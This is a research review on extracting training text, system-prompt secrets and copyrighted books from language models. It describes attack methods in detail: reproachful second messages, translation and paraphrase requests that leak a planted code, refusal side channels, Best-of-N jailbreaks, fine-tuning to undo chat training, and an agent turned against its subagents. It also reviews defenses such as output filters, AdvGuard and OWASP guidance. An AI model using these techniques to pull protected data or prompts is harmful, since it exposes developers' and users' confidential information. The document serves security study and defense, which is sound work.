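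Even so, repeated attempts fail to extract most training text. To have a 90% chance of success within 500,000 attempts, an attacker needs at least a 1 in 217,000 chance, approximately, on each attempt. When Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B, only 4.4% of the Enron emails met that threshold, compared with 0.3% of emails the model had never seen. The model probably never stored the wording of most of the Enron emails that fell short, so no amount of pressure in a conversation can extract it. *Position* (2026), a review of research on training dynamics, reaches a similar view, citing work in which attempts to tell whether Pythia had trained on a given passage barely beat random guessing.

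With the other two kinds of protected information, the model usually has what the attacker is trying to extract. But a low extraction rate for training text is mostly a sign that the model did not memorize the text, and is weak evidence of how well the model can withhold information.

However, repeated attempts can extract the few passages that a model did store. If a passage comes out in one attempt out of seven, an attacker will probably have it after five. Telling the model to keep the passage private doesn't remove it. Researchers have also recovered book text from commercial models.

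### What deduplication achieves

If repetition causes most memorization, removing repeated text from the training data should prevent much of it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated large amounts of text from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often training passages appeared. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Removing nine of ten copies can therefore reduce the risk by far more than 90%.

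Kandpal and colleagues then compared two models of the same size, one trained on web text and the other on a deduplicated version of it. In a million samples from each, the second model reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that deduplication did not harm models' ability to predict text and sometimes improved it.

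Deduplication works less well on the most frequently repeated text. In the 2022 scaling study by Carlini and colleagues, a model trained without deduplication had memorized 3.6% of the passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on deduplicated data. Deduplication made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the software had missed some of the copies.

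Software that looks for long identical stretches of text can miss copies of a passage if a few changed tokens are spread through them. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten copies of a passage, changed four tokens in the duplicates, and measured how reliably a test could detect that the model had seen the passage. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score fell only from 0.90 with exact copies to 0.87 with the altered ones.

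Facts can survive deduplication if they are repeated in different words. Wei and colleagues trained models on biographies that they had reworded each time, and attackers could still extract personal details with high accuracy. When the biographies were repeated many times, an attacker who knew only a name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings than against the one trained on exact copies. Deduplication is thus a good defense for a private email copied to a few websites, but, like differential privacy, it would do little to remove knowledge spread over many textbooks.

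More and colleagues repeated their combined attack on Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. Extraction rates were lower, but combining prompts and model versions still recovered substantially more training data than a single setup did.

### How far canary results carry over

A canary's score depends on details of the test that are unrelated to how sensitive a real record would be. The strongest example is the banking experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Each training example paired a customer's message with a model reply that repeated the customer's four-digit code. The researchers left the code visible in the message in one version and blanked it out in another.

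When the code was blanked out, the model had to memorize it to reply correctly, and the median exposure reached the maximum after 16 appearances. With the code visible, the median stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances. The model had learned to copy the code from the message, and when the researchers put in a different code, it repeated the new one every time. If a test had left the original code in the prompt, the model would have appeared to recall it perfectly despite having memorized almost nothing.

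If a customer types an account number and the assistant repeats it, training on that exchange may therefore leave the model with little memory of the number. This protection is fragile, however. In related experiments where the code was disguised in the message, for instance as a binary number, memorization usually fell between the two extremes.

Canaries also affect one another. When every code in the banking data appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.4. When the data also contained codes that were repeated more often, the median for the same codes reached the maximum. Wei and colleagues found little interference among planted books, biographies and test questions, but these have less in common than codes in one format.

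A model can partly predict an ordinary sentence but not a random string, so it has less of the sentence to store and may guess a detail correctly without having memorized it. In the *Hubble* biographies, models memorized occupations, email addresses and random identification numbers to different degrees, even from the same document. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that models memorized complex passages less often than simple ones when there were few copies, but that the difference almost disappeared when there were many.

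The main difference between these tests and a chat product is chat training. Pythia, GPT-Neo and the *Hubble* models lack it and simply continue the text they receive. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that prompting with the start of a passage suits such models better than chatbots, which are trained to answer conversationally. A chatbot may therefore have memorized a passage and still reply with a summary or a refusal when a user pastes in the opening lines. The banking experiment did use a chat-trained model, but its prompts were plain requests from the same task, and Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that adversarial prompts might extract more.

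## Secrets planted in system prompts

An attacker may fail to extract a passage of training text because the model never stored it. A secret in the system prompt, however, is in the model's context window throughout the conversation, so a failed attack is evidence of how well the model withholds information.

To test whether a model will reveal a secret, a researcher invents one, places it in the system prompt with an instruction not to reveal it, and lets an attacker send ordinary user messages. Software then searches each reply for the secret. If the secret is a random code of 16 letters and digits, a match can't be a lucky guess, and nobody has to judge whether the attack succeeded. But the search misses partial, encoded and paraphrased leaks.

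The design comes from password games. In Gandalf, a game run by the security company Lakera, players try to make a model reveal a password. Tensor Trust and a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, worked similarly. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, the published studies of these games each covered two to nine models, and attacks that Tensor Trust players devised also worked on real applications.

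### What a second message adds

Agarwal and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of leaks over more than one turn. They had ten models answer questions about news, finance, law and medicine, with 200 questions in each domain. A second message raised the average success rate of the attacks from 17.7% to 86.2%, and GPT-4's rate rose the most, from 1.6% to 99.9%. The basic prompt contained no instruction to keep anything secret, so these figures show how readily the models repeated their context on request. Only the later tests of defenses show how well they followed a confidentiality instruction.

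That message criticized the model for leaving something out, which exploited sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in when a user challenges them. The researchers ran four versions of the attack to separate the effect of the criticism from that of the demand.

| First message | Second message | Success after second message |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Reproach | 21% |
| Question only | Reproach and demand | 57.5% |
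| Question and demand | Demand | 47.2% |
| Question and demand | Reproach and demand | 86.5% |

The reproach had little effect by itself, but it raised the success rate of a repeated demand by about 39 percentage points. It also worked better when the model had actually ignored an earlier demand. Some of that increase may come from differences in wording, because the researchers drew the plain and reproachful demands from different sets of messages.

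Agarwal and colleagues scored leaks of the instructions and of the reference documents separately. After one message, the commercial models had leaked the documents in 13.4% of runs and the instructions in 10.4%. For the open models, the figures were 15.8% and 5.6%. A model that answers from a document has to repeat some of it, which may explain the difference. After the second message, most leaks contained both, and the commercial models leaked the instructions slightly more often than the documents, 79.3% compared with 73.2%.

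Two models leaked much less often when the documents were about medicine than when they were about news, although nobody had marked the medical documents as more secret. After the second message, Gemini Pro leaked in 3% of medical runs and 96.5% of news runs, and Claude 2.1 leaked in 39% and 91.5%. Google's service had cut off many of Gemini's medical replies, so a filter for sensitive content probably protected the prompt by accident.

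The researchers then tested seven defenses that a developer can add without retraining the model. One was an instruction in the system prompt to treat the prompt as sensitive and refuse requests for it. Under the two-message attack, this instruction reduced GPT-4's leak rate from 99.9% to 3.5% and GPT-3.5's from 84.6% to 0.5%. But Cohere's Command R still leaked 90% of the time, and the three open models leaked slightly more than before.

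Another defense used a second model to rewrite each user message as a question about the subject at hand. It prevented nearly all leaks in response to the first message, because the rewriter kept the real question and dropped the demand. It was less effective against the second message, which contained only the demand. With all seven defenses on, every commercial model leaked in less than 10% of runs, while the open models leaked in 48.5% to 66%.

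Training a model to refuse these attacks did not help by itself. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small open model, to answer more than 1,300 extraction attempts with a polite refusal. Without other defenses, it leaked in 97.2% of runs, compared with 95.5% before the training. The training set may have been too small, or its examples may have differed too much from the attack, which was worded like an ordinary request for documentation.

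### Orders to keep a secret

Das, Amini and Wu (2025) tested secrecy orders more widely in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, sending three kinds of single-message attack to five models. Without a secrecy order, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 revealed between 29% and 99% of the prompts, depending on the attack and the set of prompts. With the order, neither revealed any, but Gemma 2, a small open model, still revealed 65% to 75%. These results call for caution because, for each model and set of prompts, the rate with the order is the same for all three attacks to the last decimal, which is very unlikely if the researchers ran each attack separately.

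The wording of an instruction to keep the system prompt secret can also affect how much leaks. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) examines attacks that present extraction as a formatting or encoding task. Rewriting an informal request for secrecy as explicit rules substantially reduced leaks from commercial models, but helped Llama 3 8B less. Many leaks were partial, revealing, for example, a policy or the structure of the prompt. Zheng and colleagues used an automated attacker to recover system prompts from commercial models and found that simply telling a model not to reveal its prompt gave minimal protection.

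These results are compatible if training determines how much weight a model gives to an instruction to keep a secret, and if an attacker who can change tactics is more successful than one who follows a fixed list of attacks. Testing this requires many models and an adaptive attacker.

### An audit of 363 models

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* described an audit called Nevan in November 2026. The researchers tested the text models available on October 6 through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. They gave every model the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, even through translation, riddles or games. A human researcher directed the attacker, an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Software hid the code from the agent so that it couldn't carry the code from one test to the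 next.

The agent extracted the code from 296 of the 363 models and failed with 50. The other 17 gave no usable text reply, for instance because they worked only with audio or required age verification. The attack succeeded on about 86% of the models that answered. It succeeded on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, for which Das and colleagues had recorded no leaks when the models were told to keep a secret.

The table shows the kind of request that first succeeded with each model. Once a model had leaked the code, the agent moved on to models that hadn't, so it tried its later approaches on harder targets.

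| What the attacker asked the model to do | Models |
|---|---|
| Translate its instructions into French | 116 |
| Paraphrase its instructions in English | 67 |
| Translate, paraphrase or localize them in other ways involving a foreign language | 50 |
| Label the conversation as if it were a document | 21 |
| Reason in a part of the reply that users supposedly can't see | 18 |
| Play both attacker and target | 8 |
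| Change the layout of its instructions | 6 |
| Other | 10 |

About four in five of these models leaked the code while rewriting their instructions in another form. The system prompt explicitly prohibited translation, but 116 models translated the order into French, including the code. Such a request looks like a routine text task rather than a request for a secret, and the code is part of the text the model has to work on.

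After the main campaign, the agent also extracted the code from four newly released models. Of the 300 successes, 170 involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French. The agent tried French first, so the higher count doesn't show that French works better than other languages. A foreign language wasn't always necessary, since 67 models that had resisted the French request leaked the code in response to an English paraphrase. Later requests in languages such as Korean, Turkish and Afrikaans succeeded with models that had resisted both of these. The researchers did not repeat each request a fixed number of times, so repeating an earlier request may have worked on some of those models.

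Few of the successful attacks were multi-turn. At least 268 of the 296 models leaked the code in reply to the first message of a conversation. One model leaked it only after five messages, in which the agent got the model to agree to small things before asking for the code. The audit therefore mainly tests many attempts in new conversations. It gives little information about how much a long conversation weakens the resistance of a model that refuses the first request, which is what Agarwal and colleagues measured.

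In some of the researchers' own examples, the model put the developer's instruction first but failed to keep the secret code out of its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 described the request as an attempt to trick it and concluded that it should not reveal the code, but quoted the code in its reasoning. MiniMax M1 declined to repeat its system prompt because that would expose the code, but printed the code in the same reply. These examples don't fit the researchers' interpretation that in every successful extraction, the model ranked a user's request above the developer's instruction.

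Refusing a harmful request rarely reveals the withheld information, because a model can explain why it won't help with a weapon without mentioning any technical detail. But to explain why it is guarding a code, a model has to refer to the code, and it can copy the exact string from its context window. Training a model to prioritize developers' instructions would not necessarily stop it from revealing the code in such an explanation.

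The scoring has a flaw as well. The stated rule requires the exact code to appear in a reply, but the document-labeling attack, which accounts for 21 of the models counted as leaking, asked for the code in capitals. Fourteen of the code's characters are letters, so the capitalized version leaves 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible originals. This is still a serious leak, since the attacker has learned 81 of about 95 bits. Without those 21 models, the success rate would be about 79%, though some of them might have leaked the code to a later attack.

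### The models that kept the code

Of the 50 models that never produced the code, 25 came from OpenAI, five each from Anthropic and Google, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from xAI. The other ten included models from Meta, Xiaomi and several smaller developers, and services that pass each request to other models. In several product lines, older versions leaked the code but newer ones did not.

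| Product line | Last version that leaked the code | Later versions that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.4 | 5.5, 5.6, 6, 6.1 |
| Claude Opus | 4.8 | 5, 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini Flash | 3.5 | 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 |
| Grok | 4.5 | 4.6, 4.7 |

This is the main change since 2024, when a reproachful second message could extract the prompt from GPT-4 almost every time. Training in the instruction hierarchy may partly explain the change, but the researchers did not know how developers had trained each model. Newer models did not always protect the code better. GPT-5 kept it, but GPT-5.1 and 5.2 leaked it, as did some recent models from other companies, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also powered the attacking agent. The 25 OpenAI models provide less evidence than 25 independent models would, because many are variants of one another, such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol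 Pro.

Claude Fable 5 also kept the code, although its product system prompt had leaked at launch. So a leaked product prompt is a poor guide to how the same model treats a short secret that the developer has told it to guard.

In the final stage, the agent held about 2,700 conversations with the remaining models, an average of roughly 50 per model, using a dozen families of attack. It extracted the code from only one more, Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model that leaked in 5% of such conversations would still get through 50 of them without leaking about one time in thirteen, so a few of the models that kept the code may be weaker than they appear. The researchers say that a failed attack proves only that their own attempts failed.

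One survivor, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, revealed information about the code by refusing requests. When asked to repeat lists of random three-character strings, it repeated all 20 lists that contained no part of the code but refused 8 of 20 that included the code's first three characters. With the capital letter in that fragment changed to lower case, it refused 3 of 20. Some of its responses included the explanation that an item overlapped with something confidential.

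| Model | Refusals with no fragment | With the correct fragment | With the wrong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The system prompt told the models not to confirm guesses, but a model that refuses mainly when a guess is right confirms it anyway. An attacker who could test three-character fragments would have far fewer possibilities to try, since there are 62³ (238,328) such strings, compared with 62¹⁶ possible codes. The audit does not report anyone rebuilding the whole code this way, and the samples are small. But the check for exact matches would count such a model as secure throughout the attack.

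In the audit, the researchers also calculated no confidence intervals and counted a model as broken after a single leak. Their result is therefore the share of models that leaked at least once, which can't be compared with the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

Second, the system prompt called the string a secret code but did not say what it was for. If the prompt had described the same string as a bank customer's password, a model might have protected it better, because post-training also teaches models to be careful with credentials and personal data. The researchers say they did not test this and propose repeating the audit with meaningful secrets. That experiment would be especially useful for comparing confidentiality instructions with harm refusals, because it would keep the attacker, the prompt and the string the same and change only whether the secret's meaning gives the model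 a second reason to refuse.

### Defenses outside the model

Since a secrecy order works well on some models and badly on others, many defenses don't rely on the model following it. The simplest is an output filter. Das and colleagues blocked any reply that contained the whole system prompt or a sufficiently long piece of it. This reduced successful extraction from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 to 2% or less, but one attack on Llama 3 still recovered 32% of the prompts in one set. The filter compares strings, so it offers little protection against translation, which was the first approach in the Nevan campaign.

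Other defenses look for the attack in the user's messages. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which examines a series of queries. A small classifier first scores each new message and blocks obvious attempts at extraction. If the message passes, AdvGuard represents its meaning as a list of numbers, finds the most similar earlier message in the session, and links the two if they are similar enough. Repeated variations on one demand therefore form a growing cluster, while unrelated questions mostly stay separate.

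AdvGuard adds up the similarities along a cluster's links and tests statistically whether the total is unusually high. Someone revising an essay also sends many similar messages and can produce a high total, so a second classifier examines the pattern of links. For example, a chain in which each message resembles the previous one has a different pattern from a cluster in which many messages resemble a single one. If the classifier identifies an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session. It has no access to the system prompt or the model's replies.

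In tests where one query in ten was an attack, AdvGuard detected at least 94% of the queries from LeakAgent, an attacker trained by trial and error. Two existing detectors that judge each message alone caught about 35% and 72% of them. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into ordinary multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard detected every attack and wrongly flagged 1.34% to 3.42% of honest messages.

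They also placed AdvGuard between four small open models and two attackers that revise their queries after each reply. The table gives the ranges across the eight model-attacker pairs. Similarity measures how close the recovered text is in meaning to the real prompt, with a maximum of 1.

| Defense | Prompts recovered exactly | Similarity to the real prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73–95% | 0.81–0.99 |
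| Output filter | 0–19% | 0.33–0.63 |
| AdvGuard | 0–1% | 0.02–0.25 |

The output filter prevented most exact copies, but the attackers still recovered much of the meaning. AdvGuard prevented more exact copies and let the attackers recover less of the meaning. PromptKeeper checks whether a reply depends suspiciously on the system prompt and, if it does, replaces the reply. It performed about as well as AdvGuard but needs access to the prompt and to the model's probabilities.

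AdvGuard would probably do less well against the kind of attack that succeeded in the Nevan audit. AdvGuard analyzes a cluster only after 30 related messages, while most models in the audit leaked the code after one. Until then, detection depends on the first classifier, which caught at least 95% of attacks from existing collections, but only 69% when Nayan and colleagues tested it alone on attacks mixed into conversations. All the test prompts were in English, whereas more than half of the successful attacks in the audit involved another language. An attacker can also spread queries across several accounts, a case that Nayan and colleagues exclude.

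False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in these tests, because few real users are attackers. If one message in a thousand were an attack, and AdvGuard caught every attack while wrongly flagging 1.34% of honest messages, it would flag about 13 honest messages for each attack. A wrong decision by the second classifier ends an honest user's session.

The safest defense is to keep the secret out of the model's context. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in OWASP's widely used list of risks in applications built on language models, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It recommends storing passwords and database details in systems that the model can't read directly.

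OWASP considers the application's design to be the real fault. In its example, a bank chatbot's system prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who discovers the figure gains very little if the bank's ordinary software enforces the limit. But if only the chatbot enforces it, a customer can exceed the limit by talking the chatbot out of its instructions, whether or not the prompt has leaked. OWASP therefore recommends that conventional software control permissions, using fixed rules that can be audited. It also prefers an independent check on the model's output to an instruction in the prompt.

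The group published a new edition of its list on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the new edition renames the category "hidden context exposure" and extends it to any context that users aren't meant to see but an attacker can read back. That would include reference documents like those Agarwal and colleagues extracted in 2024.

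## Recovering training text and system prompts from deployed products

The researchers in the Nevan audit wrote the secret code themselves, so they could recognize it in a reply. An attacker who extracts text from a commercial product often has nothing to compare it with, because companies rarely publish their training data or full system prompts. Language models are also good at writing text that merely looks right. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*. Its version had the novel's characters and a pale figure among the trees, but no long passage matched the book. A reader without a copy of the novel could have mistaken it for a successful extraction.

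Studies of deployed products therefore have to establish what the hidden text says. They do this in very different ways, and the success rates they report depend heavily on the method.

### Matching replies against public text

One way to check whether a model has memorized its output is to look for the same text elsewhere. When researchers extracted training text from GPT-2 in 2021, they searched for candidate passages on Google by hand and confirmed about 600. Nasr, Rando and colleagues automated the search in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025). They merged four public training datasets into a nine-terabyte collection and indexed it so that software could quickly look up any string. They counted a reply as memorized if it contained 50 consecutive tokens, about 38 words, that appeared word for word in the collection.

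*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, explains the choice of 50 tokens. The researchers compared a large training dataset with news articles written after it was complete. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run of text longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe. A match of 50 tokens is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence.

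However, the search can't confirm leaks of text that exists only in a company's private data, and it misses passages that the model reproduces with small errors. The results are therefore a minimum estimate of how much text leaked.

The main target was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT at the time. When the researchers prompted it with random snippets from Wikipedia, 0.02% of its output belonged to a memorized passage, compared with 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model without the same chat training. Either the chat model had memorized much less, or its training kept it from reproducing what it had memorized.

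Nasr and colleagues gave the chat model a repetitive task. It eventually abandoned the task and produced unrelated text, much of it nonsense but some of it from the training data. With $200 of queries, they recovered 27,171 distinct memorized passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters. An automated tool flagged phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of about 15,300 replies.

Over 93% of the passages appeared only once, which suggests that many more remained to be extracted. Ecologists use similar reasoning when they mark the fish they catch and throw them back. If the next catch contains few marked fish, the lake probably holds many others. This method would underestimate the total for a language model, because some memorized passages are much less likely to appear than others.

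The attacker couldn't choose which text to recover, and the attack did not work on GPT-4. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, $113 of queries recovered text from only 23 documents. OpenAI has since patched this particular attack.

A second attack used fine-tuning, additional training that OpenAI sells to customers. Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 previously extracted passages so that the models would complete text instead of answering as an assistant. The share of replies that contained memorized text rose from 0.3% to 24% for GPT-3.5 and from 1% to 20% for GPT-4. Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. The counts excluded passages from the fine-tuning data, so the increases did not come from the models repeating those passages.

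Fine-tuning also let the attacker target specific documents. Given the start of a passage that the first attack had extracted, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reproduced the next 50 tokens over 75% of the time. For excerpts from published books, the rate was about 4%. But nobody outside OpenAI knew which of those books were in the training data, so the lower rate could reflect books missing from the training data, books the model did not memorize, or both.

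Neither attack depends on a long conversation, but both show that chat training had hidden memorized text without removing it. A low extraction rate from a chat model is therefore weak evidence that the model has memorized little.

### Extracting whole books

Extracted text is much easier to verify when it comes from a published book, because anyone can compare the output with a copy. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models, and 11 were still under copyright in the United States.

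In the first phase, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a short opening passage, usually a sentence or two long, and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used Best-of-N, a jailbreak that makes random changes to the wording and formatting of a request until one version works, with a limit of 10,000 versions per book. They moved on to the next phase if the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the rest of the opening passage.

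In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue, but gave it no more of the book. They stopped when the output was a refusal or a statement that the book had ended, when the query budget ran out, or when the service returned an error.

The researchers then measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that the model had reproduced in long, nearly exact passages:

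near-verbatim recall = *m* / |*B*|.

Here |*B*| is the number of words in the book and *m* is the number of matching words in those passages. To find *m*, software identifies runs of words that appear in the same order in both texts. It joins neighboring runs separated by at most two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. Words in the gaps don't count toward *m*. The software may also miss passages that contain frequent errors or appear out of order, so the measure tends to be too low.

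The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the second phase.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 171 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 52 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
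| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Passages this long are very unlikely to match by chance. As a further check, Ahmed and colleagues tried the attack on a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the developers finished collecting the models' training data. The first phase failed on all four models, as expected if the attack extracts only memorized text.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and the first phase failed on every model for *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel. The researchers had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was known to have memorized heavily. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on open models in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* and found that the amount memorized varied enormously between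 models and between books. The Harry Potter result is therefore good evidence that a commercial model can contain nearly all of a very popular novel, but a poor guide to how much of an average book a model contains.

GPT-4.1's low score of 4.0% is partly due to refusals. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, after reproducing about 3,200 words. The researchers recovered more of the text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. GPT-4.1 sometimes accepted a request it had earlier refused. The 4.0% therefore measures how much text one procedure extracted, and GPT-4.1 may have memorized far more.

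Ahmed and colleagues also warn against using their results to rank the models, because they adjusted the settings for each model separately and mostly report the single run that extracted the most text. Gemini's score, for instance, varied considerably depending on the settings that discourage repetition.

### Why continuing works

The second phase is a multi-turn attack, but it works differently from the reproachful second message that worked on GPT-4 in 2024. Each reply gives the model a longer stretch of the book to continue from, and longer prompts make memorized text easier to extract. The attacker adds almost no new information or pressure and needs to supply only the first sentence or two, because the model generates the rest of the prompt.

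This also explains how the attack can fail. If the model departs from the book, its invented sentences become part of the prompt, and the next reply may continue the invented version. Ahmed and colleagues saw this in most cases, with a model reproducing at least part of the first chapter before drifting from the true text.

The two models that initially refused behaved differently in long conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never refused to continue once a jailbreak had worked and the researchers had found suitable settings, but GPT-4.1 always refused eventually. Each additional message gives the attacker more text but also gives the model another chance to refuse, so a longer conversation doesn't necessarily favor the attacker.

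Output filters could also have interrupted the process. Google's service sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, although the researchers found settings that largely avoided this. In many runs, they sent hundreds of requests to continue without being blocked. This kind of leak should be easier to detect than a disguised system prompt, because a filter can look for a few long copied passages. The results therefore probably reflect how companies had configured their filters in 2025 more than what filters can do.

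### Text that chat training hides

In a later study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) extracted text from books without supplying any of it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave the models summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books, including when they were fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and the target book was by an unrelated author.

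These percentages are not comparable with rates of near-verbatim recall. Liu and colleagues generated 100 replies for each summary. After removing phrases that the summary had supplied, they counted a word as recovered if it belonged to any matching run of at least five words. Across the experiments with unrelated authors, the models recovered 48.5% of the words on average, but only 5.6% of those words were in runs longer than 50 words. The evidence is much stronger for a few books, such as *Coraline*, 69% of which GPT-4o reproduced in runs of more than 50 words.

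The controls help show where the text came from. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% on the same measure and never produced a matching run of more than 26 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long matches. If the models had only learned to write fiction from a summary, the machine-written stories should have helped more. Fine-tuning on books that were already in the training data seems to have restored the models' ability to reproduce others.

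Liu and colleagues could study the effect of chat training more directly in Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released versions from before and after that training. The earlier version, or base model, reproduced a lot of book text. The chat model reproduced almost none, but fine-tuning it recovered most of the missing text. In a similar test on Llama 2 70B, Nasr and colleagues recovered only about a third as much memorized text from the fine-tuned chat model as from the base model. So even a successful fine-tuning attack may miss some memorized text.

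The study also shows that web text is an incomplete ground truth. About 61% of the matching passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, did not appear in two large collections of web text, so a search of those collections would have missed them. The researchers could easily confirm the matches with copies of the books.

In 2023 statements quoted by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and Google made a similar claim. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under that approach, a company would have a strong reason to make extraction difficult, even if it left the memorized text in the weights.

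Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results on September 9, 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product, though it may simply have been retiring an old model. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on December 9, the attack still worked on some of the systems. All the models in these studies are now more than a year old, so the exact rates may not apply to current products.

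### System prompts with no answer key

An attacker trying to extract a system prompt can't get a copy of the original to check the result against. JustAsk, the automated attacker that Zheng and colleagues built, therefore judges its results by whether the model gives the same account of its prompt more than once.

JustAsk has a fixed list of 28 tactics, half of which take one message and half several. To choose the next one, it calculates a score for each tactic *s*:

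*r̄*ₛ + √2 · √(ln *N* / *n*ₛ).

The first term, *r̄*ₛ, is the tactic's success rate so far. *N* is the total number of attempts and *n*ₛ is the number that used this tactic, so the second term is larger for tactics that JustAsk has seldom tried. JustAsk picks the tactic with the highest score, so it favors tactics that have worked on the target but still tries those it has seldom used.

Zheng and colleagues allowed up to 20 attempts on each of 41 models. Models available only through their developers' services took 4.8 turns on average, models with public weights took 2.4, and versions that hobbyists and small groups had fine-tuned took 1.3. They link the difference to commercial developers' investment in safety.

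An extraction counted as successful if the model's replies had a consistency score of at least 0.7. To calculate the score, software converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical replies. The score was the average of two similarities, one between replies to the same tactic and one between replies to different tactics. By this measure, JustAsk succeeded on all 41 models.

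The 100% figure depends on that threshold.

| Minimum consistency score | Models counted as successes |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 90.2% |
| 0.80 | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 46.3% |

Even a stricter threshold would not rule out a stock self-description. The paper illustrates the score with two replies that list the kinds of request an assistant refuses and describe it as helpful, harmless and honest. Their similarity is 0.891, above every threshold in the table.

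The 41 models may also have had no system prompt to extract, because the researchers reached them through OpenRouter's API. A company's chat app usually adds its own system prompt, but API customers normally write theirs. Some providers may add hidden instructions anyway. If a provider adds none, any "instructions" the model outputs are either descriptions of habits it learned in training or made up.

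In 11 of the 41 cases, the model named the wrong company as its developer, most often OpenAI. Six of these models never gave the right answer with any JustAsk tactic. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training on text written by other companies' models. This is plausible, but it counts against the main result. A developer is unlikely to write a system prompt that names a competitor as the model's developer, so at least this part of the account probably came from the weights, and it still passed the consistency test.

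In the tests with a known prompt, consistency correlated with accuracy at 0.94. But all of those tests had a prompt, so they don't show what consistency score a model would get without one. Running JustAsk on models known to have no system prompt would provide that control, as the unpublished novel did for book extraction. If those models also scored above 0.7, the 100% figure would be very weak evidence about secrecy.

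### Checks against the true prompt

The strongest evidence for JustAsk comes from products whose real prompts are available. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had a main agent and several subagents for particular jobs, each with its own system prompt. The main agent disclosed its prompt when asked directly. The subagents refused at first, but disclosed theirs after the researchers told the main agent to use extraction tactics on them. The researchers recovered five prompts, totaling 6,973 tokens.

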